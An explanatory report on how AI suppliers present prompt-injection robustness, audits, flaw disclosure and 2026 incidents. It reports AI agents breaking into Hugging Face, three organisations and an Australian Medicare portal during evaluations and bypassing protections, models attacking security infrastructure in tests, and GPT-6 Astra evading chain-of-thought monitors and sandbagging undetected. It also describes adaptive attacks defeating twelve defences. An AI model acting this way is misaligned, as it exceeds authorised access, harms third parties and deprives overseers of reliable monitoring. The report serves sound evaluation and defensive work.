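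In a separate test, Gray Swan used a fixed list of 1,804 attacks from its public competitions that had each worked against several models. The test covered 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall and 0.3% in coding. A customer who saw only the 0.3% would conclude that the model was almost immune to attack as a coding agent. Shade was allowed more attempts, but that cannot explain its higher success rate, since more than half of its newer version's individual attempts succeeded. The scenarios differ, but an attacker trained on its targets is also much more dangerous than a list of attacks that worked elsewhere.

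### The fallback model

All of the successful coding attacks in the table came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that can answer when Fable 5.1's classifier blocks a request for high-risk cybersecurity work. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and the September card was the first in which all the prompt-injection tests included it.

In the test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests it answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. With the newer Shade, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and again no attack succeeded in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts (about 120 of 1,100), but these included 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about one in six attempts with a fallback, compared with less than 1% of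 attempts without one.

So a safeguard against users who want help with hacking made the service more vulnerable to strangers who plant instructions. Anthropic writes that it is working on how the classifiers interact. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed the problem. The fixed list of attacks did not reveal it either, because those attacks succeeded about as rarely with the fallback (once in 1,653 runs) as without it (four times in 5,471).

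The zeros do not prove that Fable 5.1 can withstand Shade. The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, so the attacks among the requests Fable 5.1 answered may have been weaker. Shade had also trained on earlier Claude models, which could make Opus 4.8 an unusually easy target, although a real attacker could practise on older models too.

According to Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2, most Claude applications still fall back to Opus 4.8 for flagged cybersecurity requests, while companies that build on the API have to configure the fallback themselves. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% in the new version, so Opus 4.8 should take over less often. A customer with a coding agent would need a new Shade result, with the fallback on, to know how much this change has reduced the risk.

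### Opus 5 in two cards

Anthropic also retested older models for the September card, so readers can compare two sets of published results for Claude Opus 5 from less than six weeks apart. The July figures come from the model's original card. All results below are with extended thinking.

| Test of Opus 5 | July 2026 card | September 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed list, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
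| Coding, older Shade | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 2.68%, 27 of 40 |
| Coding, newer Shade | not yet in use | 90.93%, 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser, without extra protections | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 |
| Browser, with auto mode | 0 of 129 | 0 of 110 |

The 2.0% was a headline result in July. By September the figure had more than doubled, probably because Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark. The new runs also included the fallback, but Anthropic found that fallbacks did not make its models less robust on this benchmark. Both figures are correct, but they come from different tests, so a customer who compared the July figure for Opus 5 with the September figure for Fable 5.1 would underestimate the improvement.

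In coding, the older Shade succeeded in twice as many scenarios as before. The likely reason is the fallback to Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of the requests that received a valid response in the September test of Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in the coding test, and its result with thinking was the same in both cards (7 of 40 scenarios), which supports this explanation.

The 90.93% success rate has a different explanation. Anthropic reports that the newer Shade succeeded against Opus 5 itself as well as against its fallback. In July, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of an adaptive attacker's attempts against Opus 5 in coding had succeeded. By September, an attacker from the same firm as the July one succeeded nine times out of ten. The July figure was out of date in less than six weeks, even if the model had not changed.

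Some July figures were also mistaken. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking, because a default setting in the API had changed. With the correct setting, Shade succeeded in 3.57% of attempts against Opus 5 in computer use, compared with 0.39% in the July card. The new runs also include the fallback, so the error may not account for the whole difference. Although an outside firm ran the tests, Anthropic published the wrong label. It disclosed the error beside the new results.

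The July card clarifies two points that press reports had left open about the finding of zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The attacker had ten attempts in each scenario, so the upper confidence bound of 2.3% applies to the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would succeed within ten attempts. Without protections, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and attackers succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%.

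But the September card makes the browser result less impressive. In July, Anthropic called the browser test an adaptive evaluation. In September, when it used a set of 110 scenarios, it explained that the attacks came from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7, and were then applied to the newer ones. If the July attacks had the same origin, nobody adapted them to Opus 5 or to auto mode. Blocking all such attacks is good evidence that the service stops what worked on its predecessors, but weaker evidence that it would stop someone who studies auto mode and tries to get around it.

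### Anthropic's results earlier in 2026

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, already separated results by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. In computer use with extended thinking, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. The two rates after 200 attempts match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios that Anthropic gives in its later cards. Buyers of a coding assistant and buyers of a desktop agent would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about the risk of attack.

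In coding, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 0% in February, but by July Shade broke Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios with thinking on. This does not necessarily mean that later models are less robust, because Gray Swan's attackers and scenarios may have changed in between, and there is no published run of the newer Shade against Opus 4.6. The same caveat applies to the apparent decline in robustness in computer use, where the success rate at 200 attempts without safeguards was 0% for Opus 4.5 and 78.6% for Opus 4.6, both with extended thinking.

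For Opus 4.8 in the browser, the July card confirms that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and adds that they succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios, or 63%. With safeguards, VentureBeat cites a rate of 0.5% from the May card, while the July card gives 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. The July figure is for auto mode, which Anthropic calls its strongest set of safeguards. The May figure may come from a weaker set, since both cards give the same rate without safeguards.

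Newer and more capable models have not always been harder to hijack. On the browser test without safeguards, VentureBeat lists an attack success rate of 5.9% for Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's most capable line. In July, the rate for its successor, Mythos 5, was 29.7% on what appears to be the same test. The rate for Sonnet 5, a smaller model, was 0.93%. With auto mode, no attacks succeeded against either Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. A customer of Anthropic's own browser products could reasonably choose either model, but the difference matters a great deal to a company that builds its own agent without equivalent protections.

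### What is missing from Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's tables cover the minimum facts unusually well. They list the model, the surface, the attacker, the attempt budget, both success rates and the number of scenarios. In the browser test, a program checks whether the planted instruction took effect, so the result doesn't depend on a language-model judge. In the section on prompt injection, Anthropic doesn't say whether the coding and computer-use tests are checked the same way. It also gives no confidence intervals there, although the same card has margins of error for many of its other safety results. In the computer-use test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, which gives an interval from about 2% to 43%, as wide as the one calculated above for Opus 4.5.

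Some configurations that customers use have no published attack success rate. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off. The browser tables have one column without any protections, a set-up that does not exist in the product, and one with auto mode. Customers who run Cowork without auto mode can only guess where their rate falls between the two, which for Fable 5.1 means between 0% and 2.64% of attempts.

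The cards also don't show whether the protections fail independently. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the action classifier separately, because the probes inspect what comes in and the classifier inspects what goes out. This is plausible, but a customer could check it only with the attack success rates for each layer alone and for both together, and the cards have no column for the classifier alone.

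In the coding results, the probes apparently often missed the same attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. Against the newer Shade, the probes cut the attack success rate for Sonnet 5 with thinking from 19.47% to 15.76%, a reduction of only 19%. For Opus 5 with thinking, they cut it from 90.93% to 18.21%, a reduction of 80%. If a model and its probes tend to miss the same attacks, a supplier or customer who multiplies their failure rates will underestimate how often attacks succeed. The evidence is inconclusive because much of the Opus 5 traffic went to the fallback model.

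The prompt-injection section for Fable 5.1, the current model, also has no results from people attacking the model directly. Anthropic's earlier cards included results from a live bug bounty, in which participants attacked the latest model at the time for rewards. In July, Anthropic wrote that the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up and that results would follow.

Anthropic has published some of its reasons for leaving things out. It gave another of its models, Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the card's section on the model's unwanted behaviour. The instructions listed what Anthropic did not want to publish: competitively sensitive information, details that would draw attention to ways of misusing the model, and claims it could not yet support. The review found the draft accurate but identified omissions, including two observations by outside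 partners. Anthropic replied that it could not describe these without the partners' approval. A supplier's own model is no substitute for an independent auditor, but readers did learn that something was missing and why, which they usually don't when suppliers omit information.

The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 begins with a changelog of the corrections Anthropic made two days after publication. This resembles the FactSheets proposal that suppliers should add new results without deleting old ones. Linking each old robustness figure to the later test that superseded it would be even more useful.

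### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 had one section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks against connectors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called the card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. The connector score of 0.963 was the only prompt injection result customers had, so they could not tell how a browser or coding agent would perform against such attacks.

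OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published two shorter documents about it besides the system card. The first, *Path to Astra* (2026), appeared two days before the launch. It explains why OpenAI believed Astra's safeguards were good enough for a model that can find unknown security flaws and write working attacks without step-by-step guidance. Its main figure on resistance to attack is a 91.5% refusal rate in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

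Astra did not refuse 8.5% of requests, about a fifth of the earlier model's 41%. That is a large improvement if the test was the same for both. But *Path to Astra* doesn't state how many requests were tested or how many attempts were allowed, describe the attackers, or define refusal. OpenAI presents the result as a property of the model, which suggests that the surrounding classifiers were off, though it doesn't say so. If 8.5% is the rate for a single attempt, the success rate after 20 attempts could be between 8.5% and 83%, depending on how much the requests differ in difficulty.

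In the same document, OpenAI reported how often models tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a hard cybersecurity task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI stated that the cyber safeguards were not active and that the figures do not describe normal use. It should have included a similar caveat with the jailbreak result.

*Path to Astra* is more informative about the kinds of protection around the model:

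- Training that makes the model refuse harmful cybersecurity requests.
- Classifiers that check for misuse while the service is running. Since GPT-5.6, these have included activation classifiers, which look for signs of misuse in the model's internal signals as well as in the text.
- Detection after the fact, so that OpenAI can find and disrupt abuse that got through.
- Stricter behaviour for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, with monitoring that takes in more context.
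- Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, which can stop a task automatically.
- Restricted access. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

OpenAI does not disclose the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request, the signals that make an account higher risk, or how much context its monitoring covers. There is a security reason to withhold these details, because an attacker could use them to stay just below the limits. That reason does not apply to the number of test requests or the attempt budget, which describe the test rather than the defence.

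OpenAI also doesn't say how often the safeguards stop legitimate work, although it warns that they sometimes will. Anthropic, by contrast, tested Fable 5.1's underlying model as a coding agent on malicious and permitted cybersecurity tasks. Without additional safeguards, the model refused 90.3% of the malicious tasks and completed 98.4% of the permitted ones. Customers need both kinds of figure, because a service can reach a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. OpenAI does explain what happens when the safeguards stop a task, so companies that run long automated jobs through the API can plan for it. In ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, a user may have to review the action before the task continues, but in the API the task stops.

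Much of OpenAI's testing is automated. Its attacking systems search for jailbreaks, including universal ones, which work across many different requests. OpenAI says it improved its defences against the jailbreaks found this way before it released GPT-5.6. It keeps these jailbreaks for regression testing, which means running old attacks against each new version to check that they still fail. For Astra, OpenAI also ran new rounds of attacks with its latest attacking systems. The new rounds matter more for a customer's future risk, because regression tests cover only known attacks. Neither document gives the number of new jailbreaks these rounds found or the effort each one took.

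OpenAI released the second document, *Safety overview* (2026), alongside Astra on 3 September. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol" but gives no attack success rate, and refers readers to the full system card. OpenAI discloses more about a weakness in one safeguard, the monitors that read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

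OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that without such instructions Astra breaks security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is more reassuring about accidents than about attacks, because someone who has hijacked an agent could also instruct it to hide what it is doing. *Path to Astra* discusses reasoning monitors, but a customer would need to read the *Safety overview* to learn that a model under adversarial instructions can sometimes get past them.

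### Comparing one supplier with another

When VentureBeat compared the developers' cards in June 2026, a customer could not use Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures to rank the two companies. Anthropic reported the share of browser attacks that succeeded when the attacker had several tries per scenario. OpenAI reported the share of attacks on connectors that were resisted, using a list of known attacks. The two figures cannot be converted to a common measure because the surface, the attacker and the number of attempts allowed all differ.

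Since July, Anthropic's cards have included results from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injections, which runs the same attacks against models from different companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. In the July edition, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 20.8%, although its connector score implied that 3.7% of attacks succeeded. In the September edition, the lowest rate for a model from a company other than Anthropic was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

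The differences are large enough that Claude models probably do rank ahead of the others against these attacks. But one supplier published these results about its competitors, and the test conditions differed. In July, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards. In September, it tested them with their standard blocking classifiers and the fallback, but still without protections specific to prompt injection. It tested the other models through their public services, which may have had extra protections. If they did, the comparison put Claude at a disadvantage.

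The choice of models also affects how fair the comparison is. Gray Swan takes its attacks from competitions in which people attack particular models, and those models tend to do worse on the benchmark because some of the attacks were made for them. In July, Anthropic marked Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable for this reason. In September, it left out every model that had been a target in the competitions. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes some older models, so customers who use them cannot see how they perform against the new attacks.

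Even a fair benchmark of this kind compares models only on attacks that somebody has already found. The only published results for the newer Shade, which succeeded in 91% of its coding attempts against Opus 5, are for Claude models, so it is unknown whether it would do better or worse against GPT-6 Astra or Gemini. A company choosing a coding agent would learn more from testing those models with Shade than from the benchmark. OpenAI writes that it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. Such a system could help customers compare how serious the known jailbreaks are, but they would still need to know how hard each supplier had looked for them.

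## What can a supplier show about the rest of its security, including flaws and incidents?

Attack tests cover the model and its safeguards, but an intruder with an employee's password may be able to bypass both. Customers therefore also ask about the supplier's security posture, meaning the overall state of its protections, including infrastructure, staff access, subcontractors and incident response. Suppliers mostly answer with the kinds of audit reports and certificates that cloud companies have offered for years. Many list them in a trust centre. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a trust centre as a public statement of a company's internal security, privacy and compliance practices.

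### Certificates, audits and questionnaires

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. Suppose a supplier has a rule that staff lose their access within a day of leaving. A Type 1 report covers whether the rule was in place and suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report covers a period, usually three to twelve months, and the auditor also tests whether the rule worked. The auditor might pick 25 people who left in that period and find that two could still log in a week later. The report would list this as an exception even if the overall opinion was favourable, so a customer should read the exceptions first.

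The supplier chooses which system the audit report covers and can leave out subcontractors such as its cloud host. An audit of the customer-facing API might not cover the machines the company uses to train and test its models.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how a company manages information security, including whether it assesses its risks, chooses controls to address them and reviews the results. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, takes the same approach to AI, so auditors also look at how the company assesses the effects of its AI systems on people. Certificates normally last three years, with a check each year. A certificate shows that an outside body found a working process. Under that process, the company may have knowingly accepted a serious risk, which the certificate would not list. A customer can ask for the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls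 it uses and justifies the ones it left out.

In a penetration test, specialists hired by the supplier try to break into its systems. Customers usually get a short summary, because the full report may describe flaws that have not yet been fixed. Like an attack success rate, the summary needs context, including how long the testers had and what they could access. "No critical findings" after three days on the login page is much weaker evidence than the same result after three weeks with access to the agent's tools. A customer should also check whether the test covered the model and whether the testers retested the fixes.

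The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a questionnaire for AI suppliers based on a list of 243 controls that it published in 2025. The list covers model security as well as ordinary subjects such as encryption. Standard questions make suppliers easier to compare and help clarify which precautions are the customer's job. But suppliers assess themselves unless they also pay for an outside assessment. A "yes" to a question about adversarial testing omits nearly all the details that the fictitious fingerprint supplier omitted when it reported that its service had passed.

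A customer can infer little from such documents about attacks on a model. Anthropic, for example, has listed SOC 2 reports and certificates for both ISO standards in its trust centre, and it announced the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The 2026 success rates for attacks on its coding agents ranged from 0% to 91%, depending on the model and the attacker. These rates did not affect the certificates, because the standards set no maximum. Nor did the certificates depend on whether anyone had tested the models for prompt injection.

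A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists the parts of a product and their versions. When someone announces a flaw in one of those parts, the customer can search the list instead of writing to every supplier. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now describe models and datasets too, so an inventory can name the base model, the data used to fine-tune it and the classifiers around it. The supplier writes the inventory, which does not show that any of the parts is safe, and the customer of a hosted service cannot check that it matches what is running. Omissions can also matter. Every successful coding attack in the September tests came through Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5.1, so an inventory for Fable 5.1 that listed only the main model would have missed the source of those successes.

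### How outsiders report a flaw

Audits cover the past, so a supplier also needs a way to receive reports of new flaws. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36%) had no public channel for vulnerability reports, although about a quarter of those 96 had a trust centre or a security statement. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data-science and machine-learning platforms.

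When a channel exists, the usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps the flaw private while the supplier works on it:

1. Report. The finder tells the supplier privately what the flaw is, which version it affects and how to reproduce it.
2. Confirmation. The supplier reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. Fix. The supplier repairs the product, and the finder may check the repair.
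4. Publication. The supplier or the finder describes the flaw publicly, usually with an identifier from the international CVE list, so that users can see whether they need to update. Finders often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish anyway.

OpenAI was the finder in one such case in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product through which OpenAI supplied its agents with software packages. OpenAI discovered the compromise on 5 July and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the two companies worked together to reproduce this and later flaws and validate patches. OpenAI had put its own protections in place by 6 July, but on 8 July its agents got around them through a different flaw in the same product. Fixing a reported flaw promptly is a good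 sign about a supplier, but it does not show that the product is free of other flaws.

### What changes when the flaw is in a model

Ordinary software flaws tend to behave the same way every time, so an input that crashes the program before a patch no longer does so afterwards. Model flaws are probabilistic, which complicates every step of handling them.

Suppose a researcher reports a planted instruction that hijacks an email agent in 5% of attempts. If the supplier's staff try it 20 times, they have a 36% chance of seeing no success, and they may close the report as impossible to reproduce, even though an attacker who sent the same instruction to 1,000 inboxes would hijack about 50 agents. Five vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues gave lack of reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI flaws. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes, the model version,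 its settings and the product the researcher used to access it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

One attack may also work on several suppliers' models, as the attacks on Gray Swan's fixed list did. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors too. Whoever finds such an attack therefore has to report it to each company separately, on forms that range from seven fields to 53. A customer may remain exposed to an attack that another supplier has known about for months.

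Longpre and colleagues called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers and a shared system for passing reports on in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. It is an open-source form with six required fields, and it can send one report to whichever developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases the finder selects. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form stores no reports by default, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests adding subscriptions, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Companies that build on Llama could presumably subscribe to the same tag.

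A fix is also harder to define, because no single line of code causes the fault and the supplier can't just correct one. Training the model to refuse the reported attack may leave a reworded version working, and later training for another purpose may bring the original back. A separate classifier can block the attack, but customers who use the model without it remain as vulnerable as before. Retesting is uncertain for the same statistical reason as confirming the flaw, since the attack could fail 20 times in a row after the fix by chance.

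A software advisory normally lists a safe version. For an AI model there may be no such version, because a change may only make the attack succeed less often. An advisory could instead state what the attack achieves, which models and products it affects, and how often it worked before and after the change. Customers could then decide whether to add their own protections. Publishing the exact wording of an attack that still sometimes works calls for more caution.

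### Bug bounties and legal protection

A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports. About 40% of the vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues ran one, but only 18% of all the vendors mentioned AI risks anywhere in their disclosure policies. Those that did were much more willing to accept flaws that resemble traditional security problems:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
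|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small and the study ended in August 2025, but the stated reasons for exclusion probably still apply. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI excluded some issues because they "cannot be fixed directly". These are sensible reasons not to pay for each new jailbreak, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public still has to deal with the results. It should also check a bounty programme's scope before it is reassured by a low number of reports, because a supplier whose rules exclude jailbreaks can truthfully report that it received no valid ones.

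Some suppliers have since opened separate programmes for these cases. OpenAI has a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, including third-party text that reliably hijacks a user's agent. According to Generation Digital's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, the attack must be reproducible at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easy to confirm, but it would exclude the email attack that works in 5% of attempts.

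OpenAI also pays for universal jailbreaks that get its model to answer a set of biosafety questions, and has raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The programme is private, and since 27 July 2026 it has covered GPT-5.6 but not GPT-5.5. A customer can learn from the terms which attacks OpenAI wants reported, but judging how well the model resisted the attacks would also require knowing how many people took part and how many succeeded.

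Researchers need some assurance that the supplier will not sue them or close their accounts. CyberScoop reports that the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, for good-faith security research. It was less clear how this applied to someone who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice without breaking into any system. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discouraged such work by implicitly threatening to ban the people who did it.

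In January 2026, the bug-bounty platform HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can use to authorise AI testing and promise researchers legal protection. HackerOne does not count extortion as good faith, and researchers should ask first if they are unsure. A company that adopts the text cannot authorise tests that reach into anyone else's systems. In the 2025 sample, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. A supplier without such a clause will probably hear about fewer flaws, which may make its record look better than it is.

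### Three incident disclosures from 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during internal evaluations. Such incidents can help show whether a supplier notices a problem, tells the people affected and gives the public a full account. They are poor evidence of how well the commercial products resist attack, because the models were running without those products' full safeguards.

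| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | April at the earliest | 19 June |
| Supplier identified its role | 20 July | 24 July | by 12 August |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| From access to identification | 9 days | about three months | up to 54 days |
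| From identification to notice | same day | 3 days | at least 29 days |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, announced the breach of its systems on 16 July, before anyone had linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating an alert in its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The zero days between identification and notice are less impressive than they look, because Hugging Face had discovered the breach first.

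OpenAI (2026) then published a first notice on 21 July and updated it on 29 July. A talk at the Black Hat security conference followed on 5 August and a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The report has a dated table of events, describes the role of each of two models and lists what the agents obtained, including production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI says that its own customers' data was not affected. It leaves one of the other companies involved unnamed.

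The report also contains facts that count against OpenAI. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated an alert about the agents and advised that the test did not have to stop. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) focuses on these missed signals. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June. For what happened inside Hugging Face, they also have the company's own technical post-mortem, which an earlier Fortune article (2026) reported had been published by late July.

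OpenAI writes that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Customers have to take this on trust, because it comes from OpenAI's own retrospective analysis. Its new response rule will be easier to check. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In a year, a customer could ask how often they did so, which is the kind of thing a Type 2 audit is used to check.

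Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after reading OpenAI's first notice. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs Claude models had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. Staff began the review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The most serious exposed several hundred rows of production data. When Anthropic published the notice on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations and was still trying to contact the third. Neither of the two had noticed anything.

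The notice includes the number of runs searched, which helps readers judge how thorough the review was. Dividing six by 141,006 does not give the risk of an incident, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access and does not say in how many it did. The company named the two released models involved but not the affected organisations. It withheld most transcripts to protect them, but promised one lightly redacted transcript within a week and said it was discussing an outside review with METR. A correction made on 3 August is dated separately, so readers can see what changed.

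Anthropic found the incidents through a proactive review, which it cited as one contrast with OpenAI's case. But a competitor's disclosure had prompted the review, and the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months.

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, Australian time, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and agency staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September.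 The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email.

The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified and used. It listed what the model had accessed, offered a briefing and said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. This was reasonably complete as a flaw report, but Services Australia most needed to know that somebody had already been inside its system. A notice of an intrusion needs a faster and more direct route than a report of a weakness. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". Anthropic had taken three days over the same step, although it had only six runs to explain. In October, OpenAI conceded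 to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

The harm appears to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The portal's owner had not detected the intrusion either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why. The timing is more troubling, because when OpenAI published its detailed report on Hugging Face on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare incident for at least two weeks and the Australian government had heard nothing about it. A supplier's full disclosure of one incident therefore does not show that there were no others.

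A supplier with no disclosed incidents does not necessarily have better security. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Both companies found incidents because they searched old records on a large scale. A customer can ask other suppliers whether they have done the same, how many runs they covered and what they found. It can also use the contract to require that the supplier send incident notices to a named contact rather than a public mailbox, within a set time after first recording the incident. Some laws set their own deadlines, but a contract can cover incidents that those laws do not.

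## Do published results hold up when outsiders test the service?

Most of the attack figures above come from suppliers or from firms they hired. Outsiders who test the same models often agree with the suppliers about which ones are hardest to attack. But an attack success rate near zero rarely stays that low once somebody designs attacks for the particular defence.

### Twelve defences against a stronger attacker

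The best evidence on this question comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Tests of such defences usually rely on a list of old attacks, or on general attack software that is not adapted to the defence and uses little computing power.

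Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of attack software, each of which proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
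|---|---|
| Prompts that stress the user's task or forbid harm | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor above 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also relies on a hidden check. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time.

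MetaSecAlign gives the cleanest comparison. On a benchmark for agents that use tools, a fixed set of attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The defence and the setting were the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the attacker. On the same benchmark, attack success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

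The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Against the detectors, their software also received a confidence score, which a commercial service might hide. The rates in the table therefore don't estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The table also doesn't rank the defences, because the benchmarks differ. The people in the competition had only limited information, yet on a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the search software.

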